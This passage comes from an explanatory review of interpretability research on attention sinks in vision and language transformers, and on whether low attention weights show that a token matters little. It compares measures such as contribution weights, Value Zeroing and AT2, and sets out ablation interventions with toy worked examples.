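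*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) separates these two possibilities in vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and treat each patch as a token. Like BERT, these models have a [CLS] token and let every position attend to every other.

### No-op sinks and broadcast sinks

A no-op sink has a value vector close to zero, whereas a broadcast sink has one of ordinary length and adds roughly the same vector to every position that attends to it.

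Two measurements distinguish sinks that carry information from those that don't. The first is the length of the sink's value vector relative to the others in the same head. If a head gives a sink nearly all its weight and still outputs almost nothing, the sink's value vector must be short. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.95, no value vector is longer than 10, and the output is no longer than 0.1. The other tokens share the remaining weight of 0.05, so they contribute at most 0.5. The sink's contribution is therefore at most 0.6, and its value vector is no longer than about 0.63.

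The other measurement is the rank of the head's update, meaning the number of independent directions in its outputs across all positions. If two positions give weights of 0.90 and 0.95 to a sink with the value (4, 2), they receive (3.6, 1.8) and (3.8, 1.9), which point the same way. When every output is a multiple of one vector, the rank is 1. Fesser and colleagues use a version called the stable rank, which stays close to 1 when small contributions from other tokens are mixed in:

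$$\text{stable rank}(U)=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Each row of *U* is one position's output. The *σ*s are the singular values of *U*, ordered from largest to smallest, and they measure how much of the update lies along each direction.

The rank adds less evidence than it seems to. If a sink takes nearly all the weight and has a value vector of ordinary length, every position receives nearly the same vector, so the update has rank close to 1. Neither measurement shows whether the shared vector carries information about the input, because a constant vector would give the same results.

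### Two toy tasks

In the no-op task, a model with a single attention head receives 32 random vectors. At some positions the head must add nothing, and at the others it must cancel the vector already there. The first token is the same in every input and doesn't count towards the error, so the model can use it as a sink. After training, the positions where the head should add nothing gave the first token 99.3% of their attention, while the others gave it 1.2%. The first token's value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary token's.

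Solving the broadcast task requires passing on information. A two-layer model must find which of 32 random tokens best matches a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of that token to every position. This source token has different content, and usually a different position, in each input. After training, the source token received 92.9% of the attention in layer 1 and 96.7% in layer 2.

The table shows the error on each task after a change to the sink. In the broadcast model, the changes affect one layer at a time.

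| Change | No-op model | Broadcast model, layer 1 | Broadcast model, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Zero the sink's value vector | 0.019 | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Insert the sink's value vector from another input | 0.019 | 0.102 | 1.949 |
| Insert an ordinary token's value vector from another input | 0.500 | 0.255 | 2.013 |
| Remove attention to the sink and rescale the rest | 0.144 | 0.589 | 2.269 |

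In the no-op model, the sink's value vector doesn't matter as long as it stays close to zero, but the head needs the sink as a place to put its weight. (Swapping in the value from another input has no effect because the first token never changes.)

In layer 2 of the broadcast model, the swap raises the error because the model now broadcasts the wrong token. Measured against the answer correct for the other input's source token, the error fell from 1.914 to 0.230. Putting an ordinary token's value vector in the same place raised this error to 2.123. So the layer-2 sink carries input-specific information that the model uses.

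Layer 1 gives the same token almost as much attention, and zeroing its value vector there does even more damage. But replacing that vector with the one from another input hardly matters, and moves the output only slightly towards the other input's answer (from 1.914 to 1.868). The model therefore depends on the layer-1 sink mainly for something common to all inputs. Zeroing alone would have made both sinks appear to carry the content.

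### Sinks in trained vision models

Fesser and colleagues then measured every sink they detected in the largest version of DINOv2, a widely used vision model. The sinks fell into two groups. The first was concentrated in the early-to-middle layers and had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length, as we'd expect of no-ops. In the second group, concentrated in the deeper layers, the value vectors were of ordinary length and the updates had a rank close to 1, as we'd expect of broadcasts. One of OpenAI's CLIP models also had both groups.

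Sinks also appeared only in certain heads. In a smaller DINOv2 model, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

The researchers tested whether the groups work differently by altering the sinks and measuring how much the patches' final vectors changed. For no-op sinks, zeroing the value vector or replacing it with a sink's value vector from another image had little effect, but inserting an ordinary value vector or removing attention to the sink had a much larger effect. For broadcast sinks, zeroing the value vector or removing attention to the sink changed the final vectors substantially.

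But replacing a broadcast sink's value vector with one from another image, or with the head's average sink value, changed the final vectors much less than replacing it with an ordinary value vector. So most of what these sinks broadcast is constant across inputs, as with the start marker in the invented film-review classifier.

So even together, a large value vector, a shared update and a large causal effect don't show that a sink carries information about the input. The evidence that a broadcast can be input-specific comes from the toy model, whose task required it. In the trained models, the swaps still had some effect, so the sinks may carry a little information about the image. The heads that Fesser and colleagues tested also may not be typical.

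### The handover from [CLS] to patches

In the early layers of DINOv2, [CLS] usually receives the most attention. In the deeper layers, [CLS] loses attention and certain patches become the sinks instead. Fesser and colleagues found the same shift in three other vision models, OpenCLIP, EVA and OpenAI's CLIP, though it was less pronounced in OpenAI's CLIP than in EVA.

The handover is a good test of whether low attention weights imply little information, because [CLS] receives little attention in the same layers where its vector is nearly finished. If they did, the final [CLS] vector should be a poor basis for classifying images.

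A separate set of models shows that a token can carry information without receiving very heavy attention. Fesser and colleagues trained four vision transformers from scratch and classified images using only the final [CLS] vector. One model averaged 2.02 sinks on [CLS] per image and reached 61.0% accuracy, while another averaged only 0.08 and reached 60.6%. The amount of attention [CLS] receives from other positions is evidently a poor guide to how much information it has gathered from them. But the sink count covers only very heavy attention, so [CLS] could still have received moderate weights in the model with few sinks.

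### What registers and gates change

Registers are extra tokens that developers add to a vision transformer and discard at the end. Like filler dots, they start out the same for every input. In a version of DINOv2 with four registers, the registers drew nearly all the attention that had gone to sinks on [CLS] and the patches. Most of them had short value vectors and behaved like no-ops, while a smaller group behaved like broadcasts, which are the same kinds of sink found without registers.

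Registers can help a model even if most of them are empty. Fesser and colleagues trained models with and without registers, using three random seeds for each. Adding registers raised the score for labelling the regions of an image from 0.438 to 0.499 on one benchmark and from 0.166 to 0.187 on another. Accuracy at classifying whole images stayed at about 69%.

Gates on the heads should make no-op sinks unnecessary. Two of the four models that classify images from [CLS] have gates. Two models also have a "global pathway", which combines all the tokens into one vector and adds it to every position without using attention. During their training, a penalty discouraged attention from supplying the same vector to every position. The table gives the average number of sinks per image, out of 368 heads.

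| Design | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks | Sinks of any kind on [CLS] | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 60.2% |
| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 2.02 | 61.0% |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 54.9% |
| Gates, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 60.6% |

With gates, the no-op sinks disappeared, but broadcast sinks became about 40 times as common. Broadcasts made up 3.80 of the gated model's 3.88 sinks, so nearly all of its sinks on [CLS] must have been broadcasts. Input-dependent gates removed most of the sinks in the language models that Sun and colleagues trained, but those models had many sinks to begin with, while the standard vision model had hardly any.

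The increase in broadcast sinks is more reliable than the loss of no-op sinks. The table counts a token as a sink if at least 90% of positions give it at least half their attention. If every position must do so, the standard model has only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so there is almost nothing for the gates to remove, but broadcast sinks still rise from 0.02 to 1.56. Each design was trained only once, and "broadcast" here means only that the value vector was at least half the usual length. Nobody tested whether the new sinks carried information about the image.

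The global pathway also provides an unusual counterexample to the idea that tokens with low attention weights carry little information. In one version of the toy broadcast task, the model with the pathway and the penalty gave the source token only 0.8% of the attention in layer 2, less than an equal share of 3.1%, yet the source's content still reached every position. Removing layer 2's attention output had no effect on the error, while removing its global pathway raised the error from 0.365 to 1.654. The low weight was misleading because the model had stopped using that layer's attention output. The global pathway has its own softmax weights, which gave the source an average of 65%, and ordinary transformers have no such pathway.

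### Sinks that mark groups of tokens

The usual view is that sinks in language models carry no information. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest that sinks act like a bias on the keys, taking up attention weight without adding anything to the values. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, accept this for the first token but argue that sinks later in a text do something else. One sink would be enough for a head if sinks only absorbed unused weight.

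They call their alternative "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of the tokens after it, and its value vector adds the same tag to each of them. The tokens carry this tag in the residual stream, where later layers can use it to tell one group of tokens from another.

They illustrate this with a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. The model represents each number as a vector whose first entry is the number and whose second entry, reserved for the tag, starts at −1. The separator's second entry is a large negative number, here −20. For the sequence 1, 0, [SEP], 2, 1, the model should output 1.5.

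| | 1 | 0 | [SEP] | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag before layer 1 | −1 | −1 | −20 | −1 | −1 |
| Tag after layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Weight from the last position in layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In layer 1, the two numbers after the separator attend almost entirely to it. The value matrix reverses the tag's sign, so each number receives +20 and ends up with 19. The causal mask prevents the numbers before the separator from attending to it. In layer 2, the attention score is the product of two tokens' tags, which is 361 between tagged tokens and 0 otherwise. The last position therefore splits its attention equally between 2 and 1, and the output is their average.

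A constant vector can convey something specific to the input if only some positions attend to it. The separator's value vector in layer 1 is the same in every input, so replacing it with the vector from another sequence with the separator in the same place would change nothing. By that test, the separator carries no information. But the answer to the task depends on where the separator is, and the model gets this from *which* tokens receive the vector.

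A low weight can also mislead. In layer 2, the separator's weight is practically zero, but moving the separator would still change the answer because it has already affected the other tokens through layer 1, where its weight was close to 1.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan say they prove that averaging requires this mechanism, but their theorem shows only that particular parameters solve the task, which doesn't rule out other solutions. In the revised version, *Attention Sinks* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025), they claim only that the mechanism can solve such a problem and that it emerges when a model trains on it.

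In one layer 3 head of the language model Phi-3 Medium, later tokens attended to one of two sinks, and the head's outputs formed two clusters, one for each sink. The residual stream still showed similar clusters in layer 17. This is consistent with the sinks tagging the tokens that attend to them, but it doesn't show that later layers use the tags.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan ran a more causal test, comparing three methods for removing half of a model's parameters. OATS preserves simple large-scale patterns in the weight matrices, which the researchers had linked to sinks. Wanda and SparseGPT aren't designed to preserve these patterns, and both lost a sink that OATS kept in the attention head shown. On the MMLU exam questions, all three compressed models did about equally well without worked examples. As the number of examples rose to five, the OATS model did better than the other two, and the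 SparseGPT model didn't improve.

Tags could plausibly separate one example from the next. But the methods alter much more than just the sinks, and a damaged model may perform worse on long prompts for other reasons. Deleting only the tag from the residual stream would be a better test.

The revised paper adds that probes can recover information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. If so, the tags vary with the input, unlike the constant tag in the averaging model. This probe result is the most direct evidence that some heavily attended tokens in language models carry information about the text, though the model may not use that information.

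### Secondary sinks

Some sinks later in a text don't fit the tagging account. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes tokens that behave normally in the early layers and become sinks partway through the network. In DeepSeek-14B, three tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of a reasoning text had ordinary vectors until layer 22, when the feed-forward step gave them a very large vector in almost the same direction as the first token's. Their keys and values became about as short as the first token's, as we'd expect of a no-op.

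Secondary sinks last from two to 22 layers. Those created by larger vectors get more attention and last longer. Secondary sinks tend to form on tokens with little meaning of their own, but not on all such tokens. In DeepSeek-14B, the vectors of future sinks already formed a separate cluster by layer 19 from those of similar tokens that did not become sinks, so the earlier layers had largely determined which tokens would become sinks.

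Wong and colleagues searched 11 model families and found secondary sinks only in Qwen models and models built on them, such as DeepSeek-14B. The sinks were rare in small base models and more common after extra training on mathematics. They appear at about the depth where the first token gets the least attention, so they may compensate for that reduced attention. The researchers leave open whether secondary sinks affect a model's output or performance.

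The short value vectors support the view that sinks carry little information, even sinks in the middle of a text. But Wong and colleagues looked for tokens whose vectors closely resembled the first token's (cosine similarity above 0.95). This search could easily miss a sink that adds a distinctive tag, so it can't show that such sinks are rare.

Secondary sinks also make averages over layers harder to interpret. A token that is a sink in only two of a model's layers can have a low average weight, even if those layers depend on it. This might be why Qwen3-8B deteriorated early in Cunningham and Muça Cirone's test, but no one has checked whether the tokens involved were secondary sinks.

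### Sinks as warning signs

A sink's attention weight can itself be informative. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) used the largest sink scores in each head to train a simple classifier to detect false answers. A token's sink score is the average attention it gets from its own position and later ones. The classifier did better than earlier attention-based methods in most tests on four language models and seven sets of questions.

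The strongest attention sink was almost always in the prompt and typically the start marker. Since the marker's vectors never change, any information it provides must come from how much attention other positions give it. Weaker sinks appeared more often in the model's answer, especially for maths problems.

Binkowski and colleagues argue that the useful signal comes mainly from sinks with long value vectors. They show that in Llama-3.2-3B, the middle layers the classifier relied on most were also those where the length of the attention output differed most between false and correct answers. This evidence is indirect, because the output's length depends on the attention weights and on every token's value vector. They say that it doesn't establish causation, which would require interventions to test.

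## Which measures show a token's importance better than its attention weight?

An attention weight doesn't measure what the token's value vector adds to the head's output or what the rest of the model does with that output. Some alternatives combine the weight with the length and direction of the value vector. Others use experiments to learn which heads' weights predict the model's behaviour. Researchers can also intervene by changing the token and observing the effect on the answer, without using the weight.

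### Weight, length and direction

Kobayashi and colleagues' measure for BERT multiplies a token's weight by the length of its transformed value vector. It ignores direction, so two long contributions that cancel each other both count as large. Cunningham and Muça Cirone add direction in what they call a contribution weight, the measure behind their estimate of the first token's share of the output:

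$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\times\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\times\cos(o_i,v_j)$$

Here *v<sub>j</sub>* is the token's transformed value vector and *o<sub>i</sub>* is the attention output at the receiving position, from either one head or the whole layer. A token whose vector points away from the output has a negative cosine and so a negative contribution weight.

In the "barked" example, the start marker's attention weight of 0.67 becomes a contribution weight of 0.27, while "dog" rises from 0.24 to 0.55. The invented separator has an attention weight of only 0.02, but its contribution weight is 0.27 because its value vector is (0, 30).

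Contribution weight does worse when the signal is faint. If the separator's value vector is (0, 3), its contribution weight is only 0.004, about a fifth of its attention weight. When a token is the only one that adds anything in some direction, its contribution weight depends on the square of what it adds, so a small signal gets a weight near zero. A later layer could still recover that signal, so a contribution weight near zero doesn't prove that later layers can ignore the token.

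### Removing the tokens that score highest or lowest

To compare measures, Cunningham and Muça Cirone scored each token in each head by its average contribution to all later positions. They then zeroed the value vectors of a chosen share of tokens, either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring. If a measure is good, zeroing the highest-scoring tokens should harm the model's performance a lot, and zeroing the lowest-scoring ones should harm it little. They ran the test on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, using maths word problems and educational web pages.

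Raw attention weights were the worst measure overall. Multiplying by the value vector's length helped, dividing by the length of the layer's output helped slightly more, and also accounting for direction helped most. On benchmarks such as MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy at higher removal rates when contribution weights were used to choose the tokens.

Zeroing the value vectors with the lowest attention weights did more damage than zeroing the same number with the lowest contributions. Some value vectors must therefore matter more than their low attention weights would indicate. But the test ranks tokens separately in each layer, so it doesn't identify any token that has low weights in every layer and still matters.

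In the main test, Cunningham and Muça Cirone did not zero sinks, which they identified by a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the start marker. When they allowed sinks to be zeroed too, removing the tokens with the highest attention wrecked the models immediately. When they ranked tokens by contribution weight instead, the damage grew much more gradually.

They count this against attention weights because sinks have no meaning of their own. But the test rates a measure higher when removing its top-ranked tokens does more damage, so by that standard attention weights were better at finding the tokens these models couldn't do without. Contribution weights rank a start marker low, which is useful for finding information about the text but misleading for finding what the model needs. When the lowest-ranked tokens were removed, only Qwen3-8B deteriorated early, for the reason given earlier.

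### How much of a contribution the weight explains

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also calculated how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor explains. The table gives the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B on web text.

| Factors | All tokens | First token only | All except the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 5.5 | 7.9 | 44.9 |
| Relative length | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Alignment (the cosine) | 3.6 | 51.8 | 2.8 |
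| Weight × length | 48.9 | 15.7 | 57.9 |
| Weight × alignment | 30.5 | 61.1 | 83.4 |
| Length × alignment | 2.0 | 72.5 | 2.1 |

The 5.5% in the top row is low largely because of the first token. For the other tokens, adding alignment raises the figure from 44.9% to 83.4%, while adding length raises it only to 57.9%, so alignment matters more than length. The results on maths problems were nearly the same.

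In these regressions, all three factors together would explain 100%, because the contribution weight is their product. The regressions therefore measure how closely attention tracks the contribution weight, and the removal tests are the evidence that the contribution weight tracks the model's behaviour. The regressions also depend mostly on the largest contributions, so the 44.9% figure is weak evidence about tokens with tiny weights.

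Length and alignment vary most among tokens with weights below 0.2, so attention weights in this range are the least informative about a token's contribution. Tokens with lower weights tend to have relatively longer value vectors, but the correlation is weak (−0.29 on a logarithmic scale), so the extra length usually offsets little of the low weight.

### Following the effect to the end of the layer

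A contribution weight measures a token's effect only up to the attention output. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes Value Zeroing, which measures the effect at the end of the layer, after the feed-forward step. It sets one token's value vector to zero in every head of the layer and measures how much the direction of the layer's output vector at another position changes. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights in that layer don't change.

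The paper tested this on BERT with sentences in which one word decides a grammatical choice. For instance, in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". Value Zeroing identified the deciding words better than the other layer-by-layer measures of mixing did, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

The paper then blanked out each input word and measured how much the probability of the correct form fell. For a BERT model fine-tuned on the task, the rank correlation with this fall was −0.07 for attention weights, 0.14 for weights multiplied by vector length, and 0.31 for Value Zeroing. Even the highest correlation is weak, perhaps partly because blanking a word also changes its query and key, which shifts attention everywhere else. Value Zeroing excludes this effect by design.

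### Learning which heads to trust

The best defence of attention weights as evidence comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Their method, AT2, keeps the weights and drops the assumption that every head's weights mean the same thing. Each head gets one learned coefficient:

$$\text{score}_j=\sum_h \theta_h\,a_{hj}$$

Here *a<sub>hj</sub>* is the attention that head *h* gives token *j*, averaged over the positions of the sentence the model generated, and *θ<sub>h</sub>* is the head's coefficient.

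Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples. They ran the model on each example 32 times, each time hiding a random half of the tokens by blocking attention to them in every layer and head. They recorded how likely the model was to produce its original sentence, then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible tokens tracked that probability. This training takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new sentence then takes less than half the time of a single run.

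The usual alternative estimates the scores from scratch for every sentence, which takes dozens of ablations. AT2 was about as accurate as this method was with 32 or more ablations, in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Accuracy here means both how far the sentence's probability fell when the five highest-scoring sources were removed and how well the scores predicted the effects of random ablations. A plain average over heads was much less accurate, especially for Phi-3.5-mini. The coefficients worked about equally well whether the training examples came from the task or from a general collection.

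AT2 doesn't use value vectors, but its coefficient for each head can reflect how long that head's value vectors usually are and how much later layers rely on the head. Apparently that is often enough. This supports a careful version of the low-weight inference, because a token with tiny weights in every head that has a sizeable coefficient must get a score near zero, and AT2's scores predict the effects of ablation well.

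However, the accuracy measures are close to what AT2 trains on, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that such measures tend to favour methods based on ablation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that adding up scores ignores interactions between tokens. They scored tokens from documents and from the models' own reasoning. These included punctuation, but not the start marker or template markers.

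*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) tests AT2 differently, on newer models that choose among given answers in a single run without writing any text. For 3,279 questions, people had marked which passages of a document contained the evidence. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked passage was one of the marked passages, averaged over eight models.

| Method | Extra runs per question | Average | Range |
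|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 9.9% | |
| Attention from the last position, summed over heads | none | 24.5% | 15.6–64.9% |
| Word overlap with the question | none | 39.2% | |
| AT2 | none | 56.0% | 41.5–76.2% |
| Deleting one passage at a time | one per passage | 72.2% | 62.9–80.4% |
| 128 random ablations | 128 | 80.6% | 71.7–87.1% |
| Jevidence | none | 85.4% | 73.8–90.3% |

Raw attention did worse than simple word overlap in seven of the eight models. AT2, which learns one coefficient per head, more than doubled raw attention's success rate. But it still fell well short of the ablation methods, unlike in its original tests.

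Jevidence, Cheng and colleagues' own method, is also a weighted sum of attention weights. Most of its advantage over AT2 comes from reading those weights at the few positions just before the last one, rather than at the last position, which produces the answer. This change raised the average from 63.1% to 83.5%. In the prompt format of the Gemma-based models, most of those earlier positions hold chat-template markers.

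A passage can therefore get little useful attention from the answer position and a lot more from the markers in front of it, much as the question did with the filler dots. But Cheng and colleagues didn't alter the markers' vectors, so they haven't shown that the answer depends on anything the markers collect. They also used what people consider relevant as their standard, which isn't always what the model used. Jevidence often found the right passage even when the model gave the wrong answer.

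### Five interventions

Changing a token and watching the output is the only direct way to measure its causal effect. People do this in at least five ways, and the choice can determine whether a special token looks vital or useless.

*Zeroing* the token's value vector tests the causal effect of everything the token adds, including the part that is the same for every input, but it can overstate that effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) says that zeroing even an irrelevant component can put later layers into states that don't normally occur, and found that zeroing required keeping more of the model intact.

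*Replacing the vector with its average* over many inputs keeps the constant part and removes the deviation, so it tests whether the model uses input-specific information. The result depends on which inputs are averaged. If they are all complaints, the average will keep whatever marks a text as a complaint. An average of two very different vectors may also disrupt the model because it resembles neither of them. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) addresses this by searching for the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. If even the best constant makes the predictions worse, the model must have been using the differences between inputs.

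*Blocking attention* from chosen positions to the token tests the causal effect of those positions attending to it. The result combines the effect of losing the token's content with the effect of extra attention to other tokens. Blocking only the later layers can also miss information that moved to other positions in earlier layers.

*Deleting the token* from the input tests its causal effect in the broadest sense, but it shifts every later token by one place and can leave a format that the model never saw in training. It can also understate a token's importance, because a deletion may change nothing if the input contains a second copy of the same information. In two models, Cheng and colleagues separated out the questions where deleting a single marked passage lowered the probability of the model's answer by at least 0.05. On those questions, deleting one passage at a time found the evidence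 almost as often as Jevidence did. On the rest, where the evidence was often duplicated or the model didn't need the document, deletion was 20 to 42 percentage points behind.

*Transplanting* the token's state from another text is the most specific test of whether the state carries information about its input, because the answer should then move towards the one that fits the other text. The two texts have to differ in the property of interest and match in most other ways. If the original text still supplies the same information elsewhere, the answer may move only part of the way, as it did with the dots. A constant vector can also convey information by reaching only some positions, as the separator did in the model that averages numbers, and a transplant can miss this.

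All five need a measure of the output, and the choice of that measure can change the results. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked prompt tokens by gradients, once using the model's raw score for the next token and once using that token's log-probability. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.57. Researchers should therefore choose the output measure before they see the results.

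### A marker with a weight of 0.5%

Suppose a classifier decides whether a customer's message is a complaint. The message ends with a marker token, and the final position gives that token an attention weight of 0.005 in one head and almost none in the others. Later layers multiply one direction of that head's output by 100, add the contributions from other paths, and label the message a complaint if the total is above zero. No other token adds anything in that direction.

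The attention map would look the same in each of these cases:

- **Empty:** the marker's value in that direction is always 0. Other routes supply 0.5 for a complaint and −0.5 for any other message.
- **Constant but needed:** the value is always 2, so the marker adds 0.005 × 2 × 100 = 1 to every total. Other routes supply −0.5 for a complaint and −1.5 for any other message.
- **Informative:** the value is 1 for complaints and −1 for other messages, so the marker adds 0.5 or −0.5. Other routes supply nothing.

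A complaint's total is 0.5 each time. The table shows what each intervention does to that total, assuming half of all messages are complaints and the transplant comes from a message that isn't one.

| Intervention | Empty | Constant but needed | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zero the value vector | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Replace it with its average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Block attention to the marker | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
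| Delete the marker | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Transplant the marker's state | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If none of the interventions changes the total, the marker contributes nothing to this decision. If zeroing, blocking and deleting the marker change the label, but replacing it with its average or with the marker from another message doesn't, the model relies on the part of the marker that stays the same across messages. If using the other message's marker moves the total towards that message's label, the marker carries information that the model uses. Deletion alone can't distinguish the last two cases because it does damage in both.

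The transplant needs a control that swaps in a state from another complaint, which should leave the total at 0.5. If the total drops anyway, the swap itself is disrupting the model.

Real results would be less clear-cut than the table, which omits some combinations. If zeroing does no harm but blocking does, the marker is probably taking attention weight that would otherwise go to other tokens. That can't be happening in the head where its weight is 0.5%, because blocking it there would multiply the other weights by only 1.005. The marker would have to be a sink in another head or at another position. If only deletion does harm, the likely cause is the changed format or the shifted positions.

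The "empty" pattern is the easiest to misread. A marker whose content is duplicated at the next line break could appear empty on all five tests, so researchers also need to alter groups of tokens together, as Brauer and colleagues did with the dots. A marker that holds information the model never uses would also appear empty.

The scope of the change matters as much as its type. A researcher could first alter only what this one head passes to the final position, then repeat the change in every layer and at every position. If only the wider change affects the answer, the weight of 0.5% correctly indicated that the marker has little effect through that head, and the marker affects the answer through some other route. If the narrow change is enough to affect the answer, as in the last two columns of the table, the low weight was misleading even for that head. Repeating both changes on ordinary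 words with the same weight would show whether special tokens behave differently.
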